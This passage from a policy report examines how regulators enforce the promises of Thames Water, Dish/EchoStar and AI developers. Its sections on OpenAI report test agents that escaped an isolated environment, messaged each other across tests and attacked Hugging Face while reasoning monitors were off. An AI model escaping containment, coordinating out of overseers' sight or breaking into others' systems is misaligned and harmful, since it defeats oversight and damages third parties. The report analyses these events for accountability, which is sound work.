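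That comparison overstates the cap's cost to the public, because a company facing the full $20 billion might go bankrupt and leave customers or victims with part of the cost anyway. If shareholders could pay at most $10 billion, the cap would shift only $5.7 billion away from them, which equals 19 years of savings. The cap would then be a good deal for the public if each utility caused such a fire less than about once every 19 years. Edison's equipment started major fires in 2017, in 2018 and in Altadena, though the earlier fires cost less and a utility is not always at fault. A permanent cap could also make such fires more frequent unless regulators got better at checking that utilities had done the work.

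## What can a regulator do when closing the firm would hurt the public?

PG&E kept delivering power throughout its bankruptcy because millions of Californians had no other supplier. Regulators of essential services often can't use their harshest penalty, closing the firm, without also hurting the customers they are supposed to protect, so a firm may doubt that they will ever use it.

How safe the firm feels depends largely on whether someone else could take over its work. Thames Water, England's largest water company, has polluted rivers, missed its targets and lost its shareholders' support, yet it still held its license in December 2026. Dish Network, an American satellite television company, promised in 2019 to build the country's fourth national mobile network. After its regulator opened an inquiry, Dish sold much of its spectrum, the radio frequencies that phones use. AT&T was using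 some of it within months, but Americans did not get the fourth competitor.

### How Thames Water's license works

The British government sold England's regional water companies to investors in 1989. Each holds a license, formally called an "appointment", to run the pipes and sewers in its area. One of them, Thames Water, serves about 16 million people in and around London, and households there cannot switch to a rival. In return, it must supply water, treat sewage, and maintain and extend its network.

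Ofwat, the economic regulator, sets prices every five years by a method close to the American one. It calls its version of the rate base the regulatory capital value. Ofwat also decides which improvements to fund and sets targets for leaks, pollution and other results. A company that misses a target generally has to charge customers less later.

Ofwat bases the return it allows on a typical company with moderate debt, however much the actual company has borrowed. Suppose a company has £20 billion of regulated assets and Ofwat allows a return of 4 percent, or £800 million a year. If the company has borrowed £16 billion at 3 percent, it pays £480 million in interest. Its shareholders earn the other £320 million on their £4 billion, a return of 8 percent. But if the interest rate rises to 6 percent, the company owes £960 million and loses £160 million a year. With only £11 billion of debt, it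 would still make £140 million at the higher rate. Heavy borrowing therefore raises shareholders' returns when interest rates are low, but leaves the company little money for repairs if rates rise.

The license tries to limit this risk by requiring Thames to hold two investment-grade credit ratings, which mean that rating agencies consider the company fairly safe to lend to. Charlie Maynard, an opposition member of Parliament (MP), said in a Commons debate that Thames last held an investment-grade rating in July 2024 (Westminster Brief, *Future of Thames Water*, 2026). Ministers can end a water license, but they must give 25 years' notice, so this power does not threaten a company that is failing now.

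### Debts, sewage and fines

By 2026 Thames owed about £20 billion. Its largest shareholders had written their investment down to zero two years earlier and withdrawn their directors. Lenders kept the company going with a £3 billion emergency loan at 9.7 percent interest, according to City AM's *Thames Water could dodge fines under controversial new Ofwat deal*. Maynard told Parliament that Thames spent £338 million on interest in the six months to September 2025, £133 million more than in the same period a year earlier.

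Dillon (2026), in *Thames Water*, called for the government to take the company out of its owners' hands. He said that it released sewage into rivers and lakes for 107,822 hours in 2025, added up across all its outlets, and that its latest environmental rating was again one star. Some of the releases may have been legal, because sewers are allowed to overflow in exceptional rain, but regulators have repeatedly judged the company's record to be poor.

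On May 28, 2025, Ofwat fined Thames £122.7 million. The larger part, £104.5 million, was for breaches in its sewage business and was the largest penalty Ofwat had ever issued, according to Farming News' *Ofwat fines Thames Water nearly £123m following two investigations into the company*. The other £18.2 million was for dividends that broke the rules. The larger fine was 9 percent of the relevant turnover, according to the law firm Peters & Peters. The legal maximum is 10 percent, so Ofwat could not have fined Thames much more for the sewage breaches.

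Thames was supposed to pay by August 20, but the law lets a company ask for a payment plan, and Ofwat agreed to one. By November Thames had paid 20 percent, according to *Letter from Lord Katz to Baroness Blower 13 November 2025* (Katz, 2025). That would leave about £98 million unpaid. Almost a year later, Formosa Deportiva's *Burnham urges officials to come up with more radical options* put the unpaid fines at about £100 million, which suggests that Thames had paid little or nothing more.

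Ofwat also ordered Thames Water to agree on plans to correct the breaches within six months. An order like this deals with the pollution more directly than a fine, which goes to the Treasury. But the company said its existing price settlement did not fully fund the necessary investment.

By this time fines were also much less of a deterrent. A firm keeps a promise when breaking it would cost more than it saves, but Thames's shareholders had no value left in the company to lose. The lenders would in effect pay any fine, even though they had not been running the company when most of the damage occurred.

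### Should Ofwat waive the penalties?

In May 2025 Thames Water's chief executive, Chris Weston, told MPs that the company's survival depended on leniency over fines and penalties, according to the BBC's *Thames Water fined £122.7m in biggest ever penalty*. The company's lenders wanted leniency too. More than 100 of them had formed a consortium, London & Valley Water, which offered to put new money into Thames and take it over.

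City AM reported in the spring of 2026 that Ofwat was preparing to accept "undertakings" from Thames Water in place of fines until 2030. Ofwat would still investigate breaches, but Thames would spend money on fixing them instead of paying fines to the Treasury. The Environment Agency, a separate regulator, could still fine the company. Ofwat would also suspend or loosen many performance targets, and critics called the arrangement a "regulatory holiday".

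The main argument for leniency is that penalties take money from a company that needs it for repairs, which leads to more failures and more penalties. The House of Commons environment committee (EFRA) calls this a "doom loop" in *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), and expects Thames Water to incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years.

That is about £180 million a year. At the 2025 rate, interest would cost £676 million a year, almost four times as much. Penalties worsen the company's position, but waiving them without reducing the debt would leave most of the problem unsolved.

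Thames has also had chances to correct its failures before. After Thames missed its leakage commitments, Ofwat settled in 2018 for £120 million in payments and penalties, including £65 million for customers, and a promise to improve. Ofwat found that the board had given it assurances that were not based on solid information. In another case, Ofwat proposed a £1 penalty in exchange for undertakings that included £11.1 million in compensation. Those cases concerned different failings, but they give Ofwat good reason to check any new promise closely.

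The Independent Water Commission, a review the government set up in 2024, thought a failing company might need some relief from fines to recover. The committee disagreed because the public would see this as rewarding failure. The Commission has the better case if new owners take over, since fining them for the previous owners' neglect would mainly discourage buyers. But Ofwat should name the work the company has to do in return, and collect the fine if the company doesn't do that work.

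### Special administration

British law has an alternative to closing the company or forgiving it, called special administration. The High Court appoints a manager who keeps the service running while restructuring the company or finding a buyer. Shareholders usually lose their investment, and lenders may have to write off part of the debt.

The environment secretary or Ofwat can ask the court for an order if the company is, or is likely to become, unable to pay its debts. They can also ask for one if the company has broken its main duties or an enforcement order so seriously that it should not keep its license. Emma Hardy, the water minister, called the procedure "the ultimate enforcement tool" in Parallel Parliament's *Thames Water* (2025).

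No water company has ever gone through this procedure. Britain has used a similar one for one energy firm, Bulb, which failed in 2021. A rival, Octopus Energy, took over Bulb's customers about a year later. Bulb bought energy and resold it to households but owned no network, whereas any company that took over Thames's customers would also have to take over its treatment works and sewers.

Ministers say the legal test for poor performance is hard to meet. Hardy warned in July 2026 that a case without compelling evidence could fail in court and waste a large amount of public money. The environment committee agrees that the rules are vague, and considers insolvency the only credible route. It is odd that an unpaid bill would be sufficient grounds when 107,822 hours of sewage discharges might not be.

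The government also worries about the cost. Thames needed about £2 billion to keep operating until the end of 2027, and taxpayers might have to provide it, according to Eastern Eye's *Andy Burnham wanted to seize Thames Water*. Maynard answers that the government would get its money back, because its loans would rank ahead of the existing lenders' claims. He is probably right about most of the money, but the government would have to raise it first and would risk losing some of it if no buyer offered a reasonable price.

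Thames Water's lenders could also go to court to recover their debt if the government took control, according to ARY News' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026). Officials have said that an administrator would have a legal duty to get the most for creditors. Good Law Project, a campaign group that wants special administration, argues in *Thames Water* (2026) that the administrator's overriding duty is to deliver water and sewage services. The *Water Industry Act 1991* puts the service first but also requires the administrator to protect creditors' interests. The lenders would therefore have some basis for a claim, though it looks weaker than officials suggested.

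### How lenders can postpone an insolvency

Insolvency would be the simplest ground, but the people who would lose most can keep putting it off. In September 2026 the environment committee expected Thames to run out of money at the end of the year. Its lenders then agreed to provide another £2.4 billion, enough to last until autumn 2027. Thames also proposed to delay about £12 billion of debt repayments until March 2028, according to LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due*.

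Good Law Project argues that Ofwat could end the delay at any time. Thames has been in breach of its license for more than two years, and can keep operating only because Ofwat accepted a recovery plan in 2024. If Ofwat withdrew its approval, the group says, Thames would be insolvent "at the stroke of a pen". A court might be harder to convince while the company still had cash. But lenders are providing that money in the hope of a deal, and many would presumably stop if Ofwat firmly refused one. Ofwat therefore has more influence over when Thames becomes insolvent than ministers have admitted.

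Waiting has downsides too. The emergency loans are expensive, and Thames is postponing some of its repairs. One MP warned in the July debate that protecting Thames's lenders would encourage other water companies to borrow more, because their lenders would expect the same treatment. But a sudden seizure could make lenders charge every water company more. Special administration should alarm lenders less than a new law would, because it was already in the Act when they made their loans.

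### The position at the end of 2026

The government has been undecided for most of the year. In June the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, told Ofwat that the lenders' offer was unfair to customers and would delay investment and environmental improvements. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, favored public ownership. His officials then warned him about the cost and the lawsuits. In September he promised a bill to remove the legal limits on how much of a water company the government can own, currently between 1 and 3 percent of the shares, according to LBC's *PM announces new law to allow public ownership of water firms*.

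In October his advisers were considering swapping the unpaid fines for a stake in Thames. If Thames broke the rules again, the government's share would grow, so the new owners would lose part of theirs while the company kept its cash for repairs. But a small stake would not by itself give the government control.

Burnham was also under pressure to strip Thames of its license and give its lenders nothing. If Parliament changed the insolvency rules to make that possible, lenders could complain, as South Carolina's utility did, that the state had changed the terms after they had invested. The environment committee wants any emergency law to be narrow so that it doesn't set a precedent for wide government intervention in other companies.

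At the start of December the lenders made what they called their final offer, according to LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*. They would:

- invest £3.5 billion as shareholders and make more than £6.5 billion in new loans available;
- write off £6.4 billion, or 40 percent, of what Thames owes them;
- set aside £1.47 billion to fix problems, in return for a temporary waiver of some performance penalties;
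- take no dividends during a turnaround lasting nearly a decade;
- give the government a "golden share", with a veto over major asset sales and foreign takeovers.

The repair fund is larger than the £900 million in penalties that the committee expected, so it could do more for rivers than collecting the fines would, if the lenders would not have spent the money anyway. The debt relief is less impressive because the new loans, if Thames drew on all of them, would cancel out the amount written off. However, the borrowing would pay for new assets, and the company would have more equity.

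Thames's board supports the offer, and Ofwat is reviewing it. More than two years after shareholders gave up on the company, Thames has still not faced the sanction that its license was meant to provide as a last resort.

### Dish's promise to build a fourth network

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the use of radio spectrum in the United States, had an easier task because other companies wanted Dish's licenses. Dish had spent years buying them but had hardly used them, and some of its deadlines for building a network were close.

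In 2019 T-Mobile and Sprint, two of the four national mobile companies, wanted to merge. The Justice Department thought customers would pay more if only three networks were left. It agreed to the merger that July on terms designed to turn Dish into Sprint's replacement. Dish would buy Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost Mobile brand, for $1.4 billion. It could also use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. A federal court made these terms binding in April 2020.

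The FCC gave Dish more time to use its spectrum, and in return Dish accepted new deadlines. Its 5G network had to reach 20 percent of the US population by June 14, 2022, and 70 percent by June 14, 2023. If Dish failed, it would have to pay up to $2.2 billion and could lose licenses.

Dish reported that it had met both targets. But the targets measured where a phone could get a signal, and a network can cover 70 percent of the population without winning many customers. Dish had about nine million mobile customers when it took over Boost in 2020 and a little over seven million in mid-2025. A company could meet every coverage deadline in this bargain without becoming the competitor the Justice Department wanted.

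More deadlines, for individual license areas, fell in June 2025. In September 2024 the FCC extended many of them to December 2026 or later. In exchange, EchoStar, the satellite company that had merged with Dish, promised to build faster in other places and offer a low-cost phone plan.

### From inquiry to sale

In May 2025 a new FCC chairman, Brendan Carr, opened an inquiry into whether EchoStar had met its obligations, and invited comments on the extension. EchoStar had reason to see this as hold-up, since it had kept building in reliance on a decision that the agency was now reconsidering. The FCC could reply that much of the spectrum was still idle. SpaceX had complained to the FCC that EchoStar was barely using some frequencies, and it later bought those frequencies.

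EchoStar agreed in August to sell spectrum to AT&T for $23 billion. SpaceX agreed in September to buy more of it for $17 billion and added a $2.6 billion purchase in November. EchoStar later told a federal court that it had been instructed to sell or face revocation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026).

The FCC approved the sales on May 12, 2026. AT&T completed its purchase that summer, according to Telecompaper's *AT&T completes spectrum buy from Echostar for USD 23 billion*. A federal judge also released Dish from its duty to build and run a national 5G network. The Justice Department, which had demanded that duty seven years earlier, asked for the release, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*.

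The threat did little to punish EchoStar. The company stood to receive $42.6 billion, about 19 times the largest penalty in the 2019 deal, though it lost what it had spent on its network. Another company might conclude that it can hold spectrum for years, fail to compete, and still sell at a good price. Revoking and auctioning the licenses would have brought the money to the public, but EchoStar would probably have sued, and the spectrum might have sat unused for years.

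The sale also hurt companies that had invested in Dish's network. Dish had signed long leases for space on other companies' towers, and it says the leases no longer bind it because the FCC forced the sale. At least eight companies are suing, and the FCC made EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion in case they win. EchoStar called this an "unprecedented involuntary escrow condition" (Forrester, 2026, *FCC approves EchoStar’s spectrum sale to SpaceX/AT&T*). A regulator that relies on pressure instead of a formal order may leave others to argue over who caused a breach of contract.

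### Did the public get its competitor?

EchoStar did not replace Sprint as a fourth national network. Its Boost brand still sells phone plans, but it now relies more heavily on a rival, AT&T, for much of its service. AT&T will charge it lower rates than before, which may help it cut prices, according to PhoneArena's *FCC delivers a win for wireless subscribers*. The FCC concluded that EchoStar had not played a significant role in the market and could not take on more construction. SpaceX may one day compete with the three remaining national networks, since the FCC will let it use the spectrum on the ground as well as from space, but it has no duty to replace Sprint.

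The public did get better use of the airwaves. By November 2025 AT&T was using some of the frequencies under a lease that ran until the sale closed, and download speeds rose by as much as 80 percent. The FCC also required AT&T to build on the remaining frequencies years faster than its usual rules do. SpaceX plans to connect phones where there is no ground signal.

These are real benefits, but the 2019 bargain was meant to increase competition. Selling a large part of the spectrum to one of the three companies that Dish was supposed to challenge made that goal harder to reach. The FCC might have looked for a new entrant instead, although it is unclear whether any company wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars trying again.

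### Why a threat needs a substitute

Spectrum can pass from one company to another without interrupting an essential service. AT&T could use Dish's frequencies with its own towers and staff, and Boost's customers could connect to existing networks. But London has only one set of sewers, and someone has to operate them around the clock. A replacement for Thames Water would have to run the same network, so the realistic choice is who owns and manages it.

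This affects the firm's behavior long before anyone revokes a license. Suppose a failing water company costs the public £400 million a year in pollution and poor service, and would take five years to improve on its own, for a total of £2 billion. If replacing its owners would cost £3 billion in lawsuits, emergency funding and disruption, the government will probably leave them in place, and the owners can predict this. If preparing a substitute cut the cost of replacement to £1 billion, the government would gain by acting, so the owners would have a strong reason to improve. The preparation can therefore be worth the money even if the government never needs to replace them.

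For Thames, preparation would mean emergency funding, a manager ready to take over, and buyers whom the regulator had already checked. It would also mean a published test for when the government will act. Maynard wants ministers to publish one because it would strengthen their position against the lenders. The environment committee (EFRA) wants clearer thresholds for poor performance, and would let the regulator start an insolvency case earlier if a company refused an order to raise new money from shareholders. Its *Reforming the water sector* (2026) calls for faster intervention and a real threat of special administration rather than ever larger fines.

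These proposals are sensible as long as a court must approve the takeover, so that a government cannot use a bad year as an excuse to seize a sound company. Regulators that license AI developers would need to prepare similarly if hospitals or public agencies came to depend on one company's models.

Even a smooth replacement of the firm does not fulfill its old promise. An administrator at Thames would take over the same leaking pipes and overloaded sewage works. Writing off debt would free some money for repairs, but customers or new investors would still have to pay for most of them, and the repairs would take years. The regulator has to decide who will take on the failed firm's duties as well as its assets. The FCC did this only in part. It gave AT&T a deadline for using the frequencies, but no company took on Dish's duty to compete.

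## Who can enforce the safety promises AI developers have already made?

Regulators could at least threaten to revoke Thames Water's and Dish's licenses. American AI developers don't need a general license to sell a model, so enforcing their safety promises requires another legal basis. Some promises are statements that nobody can sue to enforce, and others are statutory duties. OpenAI also made commitments to two states in return for permission to restructure.

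| Promise | Who can enforce it | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody directly | None, unless a company deceives people about what it does |
| A developer's safety framework | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Duties under the EU's AI Act | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or removal from the EU market |
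| OpenAI's restructuring commitments | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | A court order |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
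2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the same things from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump's AI safety accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge, though he called it "morally binding". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains why the accord's wording would be hard to enforce. The article's author negotiated for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can require companies to accept security conditions when foreigners invest in them. The accord's key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement". A government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because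 nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The companies use the firmer word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly about standards.

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's monitoring misses half of the break-ins its models attempt in a test, and the board committee does nothing. The company could still truthfully say it believes board committees should fix such problems. The accord does not require anyone to publish the audit, so outsiders might never hear about the failure. It also lets the company choose its own auditor.

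The accord is still useful as a statement of what six large companies consider reasonable. Those companies will find it harder to tell a legislature that outside audits are impractical, and the accord itself says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense.

### When a broken promise is deception

A public promise can have legal consequences even if nobody can enforce it as a contract. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that likes the accord's flexibility, reports the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish companies that fail to do what they announced. The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions.

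The accord's text would be a poor basis for a deception case, since it is hard to show that a belief about what companies should do is false. Later statements would be easier to test. If a developer tells customers that an outside auditor has approved its controls when no auditor has, it has misstated a fact. Promises are harder to judge, because a company that meant to hire an auditor and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. If it keeps advertising the promise after dropping the plan, it probably has.

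This power has two limits. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first gets an order against the practice, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The ban on deception also mainly protects people who rely on what a company says, and a hospital hacked by an AI agent may never have read the developer's promises. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, but must then prove a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. Its 2026 investigations of AI developers may show how far it is willing to take these powers.

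Enforcing promises this way could also lead developers to promise less. If a company's lawyers expect the FTC to compare every public statement with the company's conduct, they will advise removing dates, numbers and named tests. Regulators can prevent this only by requiring developers to make certain promises, which deception law does not do.

### State laws that bind developers to their own frameworks

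California's SB 53 requires developers to make some safety promises. Its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not make materially false statements about whether they are following the framework. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

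The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, but the company chooses what to promise about them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law amounts to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

In February 2026 his group accused OpenAI of breaking even this law when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That would have been good practice, but a court will hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule with two reasonable meanings. A law that lets a company write its own duties therefore gives it a reason to write them vaguely. The attorney general's office would not confirm that it was investigating.

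A company may also be able to choose which of its promises the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. The *Update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the older framework commits the company to work with outsiders on evaluations, while the newer one says only that it "may" seek their input. If only the newer framework counts under SB 53, the state can enforce only the weaker promise, though a misleading statement about the older one could still be deceptive.

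The fine is small for companies of this size, and they have no license to lose. If a developer could save $20 million by cutting a round of tests short, it would have to expect at least 20 maximum fines to cancel out the savings, even if the state were certain to find out. Bad publicity may deter it more than the fines do.

SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. If a developer loses control of a model, the loss counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, it is therefore unclear whether the developer would have to report it.

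New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further than either state by passing a law on audits.

### Europe can take a model off the market

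The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much stronger powers. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can follow a code of practice to show that they comply.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, about as much as California could collect for a thousand violations.

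No developer needs the Commission's permission to start selling a model, so this is not a licensing system. But a company that had to leave the EU market would lose much the same thing as a firm that lost its license. The threat is also more believable than the one against Thames Water, because most European customers could switch to a rival's model. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

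### What OpenAI promised for its restructuring

The closest thing to a licensing bargain in AI so far is a deal OpenAI made in October 2025. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. It later set up a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and by 2024 it wanted a structure that suited investors better.

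State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, so it needed to avoid a challenge from either state's attorney general. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to change the plan, the nonprofit kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

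OpenAI had bargaining power too. According to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025), OpenAI spent months describing its importance to the state's economy and implied that it might leave if Bonta blocked the plan. Bonta had been ready to sue but settled after OpenAI agreed to several conditions, and the final deal included a promise to keep its headquarters in California. The state was therefore bargaining for jobs as well as safety.

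The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the commitments. The main ones on safety and oversight are:

- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore what shareholders would earn.
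- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see its safety information.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company publishes a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff meet Bonta's office every quarter.
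- The nonprofit gives Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a move out of California.

### How binding are the commitments?

The California memorandum is much closer to a contract than the White House accord. Both sides signed it, neither can end it alone, and they agreed that a court in San Francisco would settle disputes. Most of the commitments state what OpenAI "will" do. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (*Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*, 2025) that she would sue if she had to.

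But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Bonta would have to ask the court for an order, and OpenAI might lose only the benefit of breaking its promise. The notice period gives him time to object to a major change but doesn't expressly let him veto it, so he would probably have to go to court to stop it.

OpenAI also needed the attorneys general's permission only once, for a single transaction, whereas a California utility needs a new wildfire certificate every 12 months. Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he could try to reopen the matter if it had misled him. But unwinding the whole transaction would hurt investors who had bought shares in the new company as well as the managers who broke the promise, and a judge would be reluctant to order it. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to lose its new structure over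 a broken promise.

The commitments are also hard to enforce because they mostly specify who makes safety decisions and what those people may consider, rather than which tests they must run. Suppose the directors cut a test from three months to one. They could argue that a delay would help a less careful rival reach the market first, which would be bad for humanity. They might believe this, or they might be using it to justify a decision made for revenue. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need evidence of the directors' real reasons. It is much easier to check whether OpenAI published its report or appointed another director.

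OpenAI did appoint that director. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. This overlap weakens the nonprofit's oversight, because most of its directors would be supervising decisions they had helped make.

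The safety committee has used its powers at least occasionally. In 2026 its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, that nobody at OpenAI had resisted, and that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases. His testimony is good evidence that the committee is more than a formality, but outsiders cannot judge whether two delays were enough without knowing what the committee was worried about.

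In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from the trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But by then OpenAI had its new structure, and Bonta had much less to withhold.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The commitments faced a harder test that summer. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. In July, hundreds of these agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private software.

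Not For Private Gain draws on OpenAI's own disclosures to show that the company had several chances to stop an attack by its models. Staff noticed in May that agents from separate tests were leaving each other messages, but did not understand what this meant. On June 27 responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired the weakness and resumed the tests three days later. It was not running its usual monitors of models' reasoning on these tests, and it discovered that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

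The safety committee's authority covers how OpenAI develops models as well as when it releases them, so these tests were within its remit. But the committee can use its power to halt a test only if somebody tells it that the test is going wrong, and nobody has said publicly whether it knew about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no sign that they have their own staff.

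### California sues

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Fifteen states also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta sued on November 16, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

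The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, yet deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it experimented with them. OpenAI had told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

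IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarizes the suit's two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures and let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Nuisance law is useful because it can protect people who have never used ChatGPT or heard any of OpenAI's promises.

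OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Other developers' models have also broken into outside systems. This helps OpenAI if the question is whether its precautions were unusually poor, but it helps less against the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

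### What the state could win

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money it obtained unlawfully. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it controls.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, they would owe $85 million. If it counted each customer OpenAI had misled, the total could be far higher. For comparison, the Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion.

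The court order could therefore matter more than the money. A judge might require OpenAI to isolate its test environments, keep its monitors running and report every escape to the state, and OpenAI would risk being held in contempt if it ignored these conditions. But a judge can impose them only on OpenAI, and only after the state has proved its case or shown that it needs urgent protection. An agency with licensing powers could write the same conditions into every developer's license before an attack.

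The suit also shows how hard it is to investigate a company that has no general duty to report to the state. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents it knows about (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office says the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI denies being uncooperative, and companies often contest how much a subpoena requires.

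Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, which the complaint's opening pages do not mention. Bonta had good reasons to rely on other law. To enforce the memorandum, he would have to show that directors considered profit when making a safety decision, or that OpenAI had not given the safety committee its promised role. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its engineers did, and the statute already provides a penalty.

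OpenAI also agreed to meet Bonta's office regularly and to make sure it received "timely information about its operations". If the company was losing control of agents in the spring and did not mention it at those meetings, Bonta might argue that it had broken this promise too. But the wording is loose enough that OpenAI could reply that it had provided the information the two sides had agreed to discuss. The question would be much easier to settle if the memorandum had listed the incidents OpenAI must report and set a deadline for reporting them.

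### How Washington restrained releases

State officials have mostly acted after something went wrong. During the same months, the federal government tried to influence which models developers could release.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced voluntary testing agreements that let it evaluate models before their public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

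The Commerce Department then issued a mandatory export-control directive on Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology. A company that sells a model over the internet may not be able to tell reliably which customers are foreign, so export controls can force it to withhold the model from everyone. The Cato Institute cites the controls on Anthropic's models as an example of a de facto market ban. The U.S. government also limited the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

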